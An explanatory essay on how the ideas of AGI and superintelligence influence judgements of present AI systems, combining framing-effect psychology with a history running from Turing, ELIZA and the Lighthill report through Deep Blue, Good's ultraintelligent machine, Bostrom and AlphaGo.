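# How the ideas of AGI and superintelligence affect judgements of present AI systems

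## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and how a label can affect a judgement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed test, and researchers disagree about whether AGI is far off, close or already here. Still, people have long judged existing AI partly by comparing it with the AI they expect. Computer scientists did so in the 1950s, and companies, journalists, voters and governments do so now. The comparison can change what someone believes about a program even when the program hasn't changed. Whether it changes the belief and whether it makes the belief more accurate are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

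### Narrow, general and superintelligent

The simplest category is narrow AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI capabilities and risks, defines it as AI for one task or a few very similar tasks, such as ranking web search results or playing chess. A program that can only play chess is narrow AI, even though it may beat every grandmaster.

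Large language models are harder to classify as narrow or general. Developers train them on huge amounts of text just to predict how a text continues, but the resulting models can translate, write code and answer questions about tax. Some people call them narrow because predicting words is a single task. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) replies that predicting text well takes so many abilities that the training produces a surprisingly general system. Today's chatbots run on large language models, as do AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

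A system's breadth is distinct from its level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. A superintelligence would be both extremely broad and extremely capable. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, on which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". However, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

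### One system, two verdicts

No definition of AGI is generally accepted, and whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition used. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, qualifies if AGI means a program that can do an open-ended range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig used roughly this standard when they announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% on the paper's set of tests, which were adapted from human psychology and on which 100% stands for AGI.

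Definitions of AGI measure different things, so better tests would not settle whether present systems qualify. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A system could replace most office workers and still learn new skills slowly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that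 machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight.

Aguirre gives two reasons why the phrase "human level" does not help much. People differ so widely at any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level, and an AI that equals people in some respects will be far above or below them in others. He sets "full" AGI at the level of top experts in essentially all cognitive tasks, which no human reaches, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at the level of one well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard altogether. It argues that human abilities are a limited set, so a definition based on them is not general, and that a definition covering everything computable is not feasible.

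### When a category pulls and when it pushes

A framing effect, by the standard definition in Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality*, occurs when equivalent descriptions lead to different decisions. For example, more people accept a medical treatment with "an 80% survival rate" than one with "a 20% mortality rate", though the two rates are equivalent. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) found that shoppers rated ground beef more favourably when it was described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The gap narrowed after they tasted the meat. This is a reason to expect a label to sway newcomers to an AI system more than its daily users.

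"Language software" and "early AGI" are not strictly equivalent, because calling a system "early AGI" is a bolder claim. For AI, it is more useful to define a framing effect broadly, as any change in judgement that comes from the description while the system itself stays the same.

A label can move a judgement towards the category it brings to mind, which is called assimilation, or away from it, which is called contrast. In *Mental Construal Processes*, Schwarz and Bless (2007) explain when each happens with their inclusion/exclusion model. In this model, a person evaluating something uses whatever comes most readily to mind to form one mental picture of the thing and another of a standard to compare it with. The same information produces assimilation if it enters the picture of the thing and contrast if it enters the standard.

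In their example, thinking about Richard Nixon and his scandal lowers people's trust in politicians as a group, because Nixon is one of them. But it makes Bill Clinton look more trustworthy, because he compares well with Nixon. Schwarz and Bless had tested this with German politicians and found that thinking about a scandal-ridden one lowered trust in politicians generally but raised it for every individual politician the participants rated.

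A few words can reverse the effect. In another experiment, first-year students recalled a good or bad event from the past two years, and those who recalled a good one were more satisfied with their lives. Other students got the same request with a reminder that those two years came before university, and for them a good memory made the present look worse. The reminder had separated that period from the present. The effect also depends on how many features an example shares with the thing being judged. Moderate examples tend to pull a judgement towards themselves, while extreme ones, which share few features with it, tend to become the standard for comparison.

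Applied to AI, the model implies that the words around a category matter as much as the category. "Early AGI" puts an assistant inside the category, so people should credit it with some of what they associate with AGI. "Not yet AGI" makes AGI the standard of comparison, so the same assistant should look weak. Superintelligence is so extreme that contrast seems more likely. These predictions come from research on politicians and students, and only experiments with AI labels can test them.

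The model deals with good and bad evaluations, but many people see AGI as both impressive and dangerous. If people assimilate an assistant to AGI, they might think it more capable but trust it less. Bless and Schwarz (2010) stress in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* that "assimilation" and "contrast" describe only the direction of an influence, so neither term implies a mistake.

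### Four routes to a judgement

The idea of AGI or superintelligence can affect how people judge a present system by changing what they expect to see, what evaluators choose to measure, and which problems get attention. What someone gains by declaring that AGI or superintelligence has arrived can also affect the judgement.

Psychologists have described most directly how a label can affect a judgement through expectation. People interpret ambiguous information using whichever relevant concept is foremost in their minds. An odd but workable answer from a chatbot may look like insight to someone thinking about AGI and like luck to someone thinking about autocomplete.

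A label can affect a judgement before there is a result to interpret, by influencing what evaluators choose to test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and someone has to choose the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to compare AI with an educated adult, so they tested ten broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of 2025, scored 57%. It earned 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but none of the 10 for storing new long-term memories. An evaluator who cared only about the first three abilities would report 97% for the same model. Both scores are correct, but readers who saw only one of them would get very different ideas of GPT-5, depending on which they saw. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that other weightings could be reasonable and that a single total can mislead.

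A label can affect which problems get attention. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which excluded those four subjects. The label in this case was "frontier", which is closely related to AGI but less speculative. The change shows how an interest in the most advanced systems can decide what a report of this standing examines. It does not show that anyone came to care less about privacy, because the report was meant to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

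Declaring that AGI has arrived can also be profitable. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI determines when its arrival can be announced, and that the announcement can change company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and a company's definition easily becomes tied to the features of its own product. These arguments about incentives do not show that any particular announcement was insincere or that anyone believed it.

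A seller's incentives affect how informative a label is to the buyer. Sher and McKenzie point out that if speakers use a description more often when some fact is true, a listener who hears it has good reason to think the fact more likely. Suppose half of all new assistants are strong, and sellers call 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones "early AGI". A buyer who hears the label should raise the chance that the product is strong from 50% to 75%. But if sellers also put the label on 60% of the weak ones, the chance stays at 50%, and the label gives the buyer no reason to think better of the product.

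### Influence and distortion

A label can change people's judgements for good or bad reasons, and we can't tell which from the size of the change. Suppose researchers describe the same AI assistant to two groups and ask them to guess what share of a set of office tasks it completes. The group told that it is "language software" guesses 50% on average, and the group told that it is "early AGI" guesses 70%. The assistant actually completes 65%.

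The "early AGI" group guessed 70% and the "language software" group guessed 50%, so the label shifted the guess by 20 points, which is a large framing effect. The assistant completed 65%, which put the "early AGI" group off by 5 points and the "language software" group off by 15. Had it completed 55%, the same shift would have made the guess less accurate. The "early AGI" label leads to the more accurate guess only when the result is above 60%, halfway between the two guesses.

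Distortion is a framing effect that moves a judgement further from what can be measured about the system. If *a* and *b* are the average guesses under the first and second labels, and *t* is the true rate, the influence of the label is *b* − *a*. Switching from the first label to the second distorts the average judgement only if |*b* − *t*| is larger than |*a* − *t*|. A study that reports *a* and *b* without *t* can therefore demonstrate influence but not distortion.

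Researchers therefore have to measure the system as well as the people judging it to show that a label distorts judgement. They need to assign the labels at random, ask for a judgement that has a checkable answer, and run the system on the same tasks under the conditions they described to participants. A third group that gets no label would show whether one label raised the guesses or the other lowered them. Researchers can't ask only "How intelligent is this assistant?", because nobody can say what the right answer is.

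An average can also hide differences between tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe present capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. Suppose the invented assistant completes 95% of writing tasks and 35% of scheduling tasks, or 65% overall if there are equally many of each. The "early AGI" group guesses 70% for both kinds, while the "language software" group guesses 80% for writing and 20% for scheduling. The first group is still closer on the overall average, but the second is closer on each kind of task. Its guesses are off by 15 points on both, while the first group's are off by 25 on writing and 35 on scheduling. The "language software" label would therefore be more useful to someone deciding which tasks to give the assistant.

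### Why use future categories at all

Judging every system only on what it does today could avoid these difficulties, but the main argument against it is that preparation for later systems may then start too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but acting too early may lock in measures that do not work. A category for systems that do not yet exist helps people prepare for them before the evidence is complete.

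An AGI scale also draws attention to trends, which a single model's score cannot show. GPT-5 scored 57%, up from GPT-4's 27% on the same scale two years earlier. That rise looks like a reason to plan, even though 57% alone looks like a failing grade. Both models scored zero on storing new memories, a gap that a test of knowledge alone would have missed. Aguirre similarly defends threshold terms. He concedes that they are reductive but keeps them because they mark the levels at which he expects AI's effects on society to change.

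This is an argument for having some future categories, but AGI may not be the most useful one. Hendrycks and colleagues also define AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, AI that can run a sophisticated cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, and AI that can carry out all of AI research without human help. They note that any of these could arrive before AGI. If one did, a government that had tied its preparations to AGI would be late.

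## 1950 to 1997: programs judged against promised human-level machines

Computer scientists compared programs with the machines they hoped to build before their field had a name. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could converse in writing so well that ordinary people would take it for a human. He thought that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, points to a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that whether something seems intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who has worked out a machine's rules will see less intelligence in it than someone who hasn't.

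### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known early predictions about AI in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a speech that Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and compose music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. They also said that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

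Their own programs could do much less. With the programmer Cliff Shaw they had written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic by working backwards from the statement to be proved. It used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to avoid trying every possibility. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Mathematicians had known all 52 for decades, and no chess program of the time could challenge a decent amateur. But in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) were trying to explain how people solve problems. If a logic program worked the way human thought does, it was also a start on chess, music and psychology.

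According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. He was right that they would not come true within ten years. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the speech. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, though a human had posed it and its importance is debatable. The music prediction is harder to date because it depends on critics' judgement, but by the 1990s David Cope's software was writing pieces that some listeners took for Bach. Computer models changed psychology, but most psychological theories never became programs.

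The predictions were therefore more wrong about timing than about what computers would be able to do. In chess, computers eventually did what Simon and Newell predicted, but it took four times as long as they had said. That error mattered a great deal to anyone deciding in 1958 how much the Logic Theorist was worth.

### Dreyfus and the first step

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls a larger prediction from 1960, when Simon said that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who set out his case against the field in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), thought that researchers were misreading their own successes. They assumed that all programs lie on a single line ending in human-level AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took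 from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards a Moon landing.

Sometimes, though, a small climb is progress towards the Moon. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, which is lower than many trees, and the rockets that carried astronauts to the Moon also burned liquid fuel. An observer could not have told from height alone that the rocket was a better start than a monkey climbing a tree. But physicists already had an equation for how a rocket's speed depends on its fuel and exhaust, and it set no limit near that height. A first step is much better evidence of progress when there is a reason like this to think the method will keep working.

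Chess programs of the 1950s looked ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions, and Deep Blue won by doing this far faster. The early programs did turn out to be a first step towards a chess champion, but not necessarily towards general intelligence.

The perceptron, an early neural network, is a harder case for Dreyfus. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The story was based on a demonstration in which a computer learned to tell left from right. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and enthusiasm faded. Yet the deep neural networks behind today's chatbots descend from the perceptron. It was a real first step towards them, although their development took more than half a century and the 1958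 demonstration gave nobody good grounds for expecting it.

These examples are picked with hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate how often first steps lead anywhere. They do show that Dreyfus's argument works as a warning but doesn't prove that the goal is out of reach. An early success is also some evidence, because if failure at draughts would have made machine intelligence look less likely, success must make it look at least slightly more likely. But it gives very little indication of how far there is to go.

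Dreyfus sometimes made the reverse mistake of treating what machines could not yet do as a guide to what they would never do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his argument that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. By the late 1980s, engineers had built a robot that played the game.

### ELIZA

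Simon and Newell at least knew how their programs worked, but most people who used ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did not know how it worked. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that looks for keywords in a typed sentence and rearranges the sentence around them. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words.

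In his sample conversation, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come, and the program prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". A little later she types "I need some help, that much seems certain", and gets the reply "WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT SOME HELP". The script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper shows where that question came from:

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right, finds the keyword "I" and changes it to "you".
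2. It reaches the comma and, because it already has a keyword, throws away everything after it. That leaves "you need some help".
3. It tries patterns associated with the keyword until one fits. Here the pattern is any words, then "you", then "want" or "need", then any words. The last part is "some help".
4. It attaches "some help" to a stock opening, "What would it mean to you if you got".

No step requires information about what help is, so "I need some gravel" would produce the same question about gravel. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark that contained the word "my".

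Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without looking stupid. If a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and Weizenbaum stresses that they themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they found in the program. Some of them, he reports, were very hard to convince that they had not been talking to a human. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes another reaction. Weizenbaum doesn't report how many people were fooled or for how long, so his paper is good evidence that this happened but not of how common it was.

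ELIZA worked best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. That instruction was a label that put the program in a human role, which should produce assimilation. Weizenbaum proposed testing this with experiments in which people would believe that a human in another room was typing the replies. He also asked what people would come to believe about the program if they knew it was a machine.

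He also wrote that once a reader understands a program, its "magic crumbles away" and the reader thinks "I could have written that". This lower opinion is more accurate for ELIZA, since the program contained very little. Applying the same reasoning to every program would be a mistake, because even a program that does something hard consists of steps that someone could in principle follow.

### The Lighthill report

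In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, divided the work into three categories, which he lettered A, B and C:

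- **Advanced automation (A)** was engineering meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures.
- **Building robots (B)** covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. Lighthill called it a "bridge" because its main justification was what it could contribute to the other two.
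- **Computer-based research on the central nervous system (C)** used computer models to study brains and psychology.

Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in automation and in brain research. He concluded that building robots was failing, and that without it there was no reason to treat AI as a single field. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead faces *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences. With 30 choices, six steps give 729 million sequences and eight give about 656 billion. Heuristics reduce the number, but Lighthill argued that they worked only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem. He wrote that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

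James Lighthill considered judging AI only by what it had achieved, but decided against it because researchers were still making "wild predictions". Scientists had written to him in 1972 about a possible all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than humans by 2000. He suggested that discouragement was deepest about robots because expectations there had been highest. This is a contrast effect, in which existing programs are judged against the promised machine.

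The council printed Lighthill's report with a reply by Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, who objected that the failure of the wilder forecasts was irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had done. This seems right for judging what a program can do, but less clearly right for deciding whom to fund, because funders have to rely on researchers' forecasts and the accuracy of earlier ones matters.

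Sutherland also said that B should stand for "basic" research, with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", likewise complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific activity, studying how problems can be solved whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. Lighthill could therefore credit the work only with its usefulness to other fields. McCarthy added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to address it.

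But McCarthy conceded that the field had faults. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something new and published it without explaining what anyone could learn from it. He regretted that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. He accepted Lighthill's description of chess programs as no better than experienced amateurs, and mentioned a £250 bet, which he later lost, that they would improve by 1978.

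The computer scientist Roger Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. He warned against either ending support for all of them or giving them all privileged access to funding.

An overview published with the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major national effort began only in September 1982 and became part of the government's Alvey programme. Mitchell also reports sharp funding cuts in Britain and in the United States, where a government-commissioned report had been just as negative. It is hard to say how much of the British decline was due to Lighthill. He made no costed recommendations, and even Sutherland thought there was little first-class basic AI research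 in Britain and advised against spending a large sum at once.

Lighthill's report describes the AI of 1972 fairly well. He was also right to report that general systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge were unrealistic for the twentieth century. He was less accurate about particular tasks. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

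### UNDERSTAND and G0034

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, thought his colleagues were also misleading themselves through the names they gave to parts of their programs. A mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics", because they describe what the programmer hopes the code does. A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed without evidence that the program understands, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

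His remedy was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. If ELIZA's main routine had been called UNDERSTAND, a reader who saw a sentence go in and a sympathetic question come out would naturally think that the routine had grasped the sentence. Under the name G0034, the reader would see only a routine that finds a keyword, splits the sentence around it and fills in a template. Weizenbaum held that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told. G0034 fails this test. If a user says he isn't married and later mentions his wife, the routine can't infer that he may be divorced or widowed, because it discards nearly everything the user types.

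A claim that a program understands something can still hold up after the program's routines are renamed. Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s conversed about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. According to Lighthill, it carried out commands, queried those that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about where the blocks were and had been. It would still do all this with every routine renamed, and it could do so only by keeping track of the blocks. That is a reasonable case for some part of understanding, though only of the blocks and table. Renaming the routines removes the support a claim gets from their names, but not any support it gets from the program's behaviour and code.

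McDermott used examples and ridicule rather than an experiment, so he did not establish how far such names change anyone's opinion. According to Ireson-Paine, he admitted to making the mistakes he mocked. Mitchell extends his point to the names of benchmarks. When a program outscored people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading, though the tests covered only very limited versions of that ability.

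### Deep Blue and the AI effect

AI researchers also complained that once a computer could do something, critics denied that it took intelligence, a habit now known as the AI effect. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that "that's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Gonçalves treats the AI effect as the counterpart of the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to see intelligence in a program that has little. He argues that Turing wanted ordinary people as judges partly because he expected experts to explain a machine's intelligence away.

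Deep Blue's chess victory in May 1997 is the standard example. The machine could evaluate about 200 million positions a second. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), nearly all commentators agreed that if simple search and a massive database could win at chess, then chess did not require intelligence. Other people overestimated how close the victory brought machines to human-level intelligence. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) describes a New York Times article that imagined successors called "Deeper Blue" and "Deepest Blue", which might want to become famous and even achieve consciousness.

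Some critics can't fairly be accused of moving the standard after a machine won, because they had never accepted chess as a test of intelligence. When Turing suggested it as one in the 1940s, Gonçalves writes, his opponents dismissed it as rule-bound. Lighthill argued 24 years before the match that the intelligence in a chess program came from the people who wrote it, and that the computer contributed speed and reliability. McCorduck's "chorus" may often have been different people objecting at different times, rather than the same people changing their standard.

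McCarthy had predicted that master-level chess would require programs that could recognise and use "chess ideas", not just better versions of existing search methods. Deep Blue had a good deal of chess knowledge built in, but its strength came mainly from faster search. People who had valued chess as a test because they shared McCarthy's expectation could reasonably value it less after Deep Blue's victory.

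François Chollet gives a more general reason in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People become good at chess by using a general ability to learn, so their skill is a sign of that ability. A machine can get the skill from its designers instead. On this view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue was the IBM team's, and the AI effect is a confusion between the process of producing a skill and the skill itself. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) likewise suggests that people withhold the word "intelligent" from Deep Blue more because it excelled in only one domain than because it used brute force.

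The second reading, that winning at chess turned out to be a poor sign of general intelligence, is the stronger one for Deep Blue. Later revisions may not all be equally sound. A critic who drops a test because of how a machine passed it should be able to say what kind of pass would have counted. The objection that a machine is too narrow meets this condition, because a machine could turn out not to be narrow, but "It is only computation" would rule out any computer whatever it did. Language is therefore a more awkward case for the critics than chess. Gonçalves asks who, before machines mastered it, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. A program that can converse about almost anything is not confined to one domain, so narrowness, the best reason for discounting Deep Blue, is a much weaker objection to it.

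## 1997 to 2018: AGI and superintelligence become names for a goal

By the end of 1997, two writers had separately defined the machines that people now compare AI systems with. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" in a paper about when it would arrive.

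Gubrud's paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology is undated, but he mentions a recent American test of an antisatellite laser, which took place in October 1997. He used "artificial general intelligence" to mean systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He feared that a country with such systems could run its mines, factories and armies without people, who get tired and sometimes refuse to fight. He treated AGI as a danger point for arms control and did not use the term to judge the programs of 1997, though he noted that computers were already replacing brains in many lines of work.

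### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of superintelligence is older than that of AGI. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, I. J. Good (1959), a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, told an IBM audience that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

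His best-known version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. That is the year of publication. The blog post *Good 1964* reproduces a footnote in which he dates the talks behind the paper to 1962 and 1963 and the finished text to May 1964. The argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
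2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines design better ones still, and human intelligence is left far behind.

The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

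By definition, the machine could design better machines than people can, but the improvements might not keep coming at the same rate. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. If the gains stay constant or grow, the total has no limit. Good's argument also changes which existing programs deserve attention. A mediocre program that designs AI could matter a great deal, while a champion chess program is little evidence of whether an intelligence explosion is near.

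### Bostrom's superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The same definition appears in a draft dated 10 December (Bostrom, 1997). It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects and cannot, for example, be talked with as a person can.

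Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He started with hardware, estimating the brain's computing power by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which comes to roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. An estimate scaled up from the retina gave only 10<sup>14</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which was 0.0015% of the first estimate and 1.5% of the second.

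Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024. They reached them in 2005 and 2018. No human-level AI appeared in 2005, but he had said that software was a separate problem. He judged existing software by whether it might lead to superintelligence. Cyc was a program whose developers had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules of thumb by hand. Bostrom wrote that it might be good for some practical tasks but would hardly persuade sceptics that superintelligence was coming. That shortcoming didn't matter to people who needed Cyc for one of those tasks.

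Bostrom used both terms in his 2009 contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* He wrote that human-level artificial general intelligence did not seem imminent and might take decades or centuries, but that the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker. On this view, AGI matters mostly as a step towards superintelligence. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), the book also set a higher standard for machines, because it compares them with the combined intellect of humanity as well as with individuals.

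### A title for a book

AI researchers came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broad, human-level AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned about Gubrud a few years later.

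*Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) relays a different account from Peter Voss, another researcher, in which Voss, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. Goertzel's date of "around 2002" is a recollection, and his memory for dates isn't perfect. He puts the book he edited with Pennachin in 2005, but the publisher's page gives 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007. In both accounts, though, the choice was made in the early 2000s and Legg was involved.

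The editors considered how the name would reflect on existing systems. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but that implied calling other systems "weak AI", and Goertzel thought it needlessly insulting to call a program like Deep Blue weak when it played such strong chess. "Strong AI" also had a separate meaning in philosophy, concerning whether machines could have minds. Goertzel admitted that "general" was a problem too, since no real intelligence is good at everything.

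The main defence of the term is that most of the field had stopped working on general ability, and those who still wanted to had no name for it. The book's description quotes Marvin Minsky, who complained in 2000 that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that his first AGI workshop, in 2006, showed him how many researchers were interested in the subject but kept quiet because they feared for their reputations.

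That is plausible given the loss of confidence after the Lighthill report, but people who come to an AGI workshop are not a representative sample of the field, and McCarthy and others had kept writing about human-level AI. Goertzel's point about method is stronger. Earlier discussions tended to tie the goal to one approach, such as logic, and he wanted a name that logicians, neuroscientists and roboticists could share. He concedes that nobody can tell how the field would have developed without his efforts.

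### AlphaGo and the class of narrow AI

Once AGI was the goal, every program that worked became "narrow AI". The term covered spam filters, champion chess programs and speech recognisers, which had little in common except that they were not general. Similarly, zoologists call any animal without a backbone an invertebrate, whether it is an octopus or a sponge. The label "narrow" is accurate and sometimes useful. People can infer from it that a chess program can't filter spam, but not how well a program does its own job or how it learned to do it.

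The label describes AlphaGo only in part. Google DeepMind, the company Legg had co-founded, built the program, which in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Engineers had built much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, whereas AlphaGo learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then from playing against itself. In the second game it made a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Its network had put the chance of a human player choosing that move at about one in 10,000.

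Some people took the win by AlphaGo, which could only play Go, as a sign that general AI was close. One commenter on the website Slashdot concluded that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, replied that this was completely wrong, because machines still could not learn about the world by observing it without labels or rewards, as people and animals mostly do. The commenter saw AlphaGo as similar to true AI, while LeCun used true AI as the standard for judging existing machines. Two days after the match, South Korea's government announced about a trillion won of AI funding over five years. Officials had already been working on a plan, but President Park Geun-hye said the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI before it was too late.

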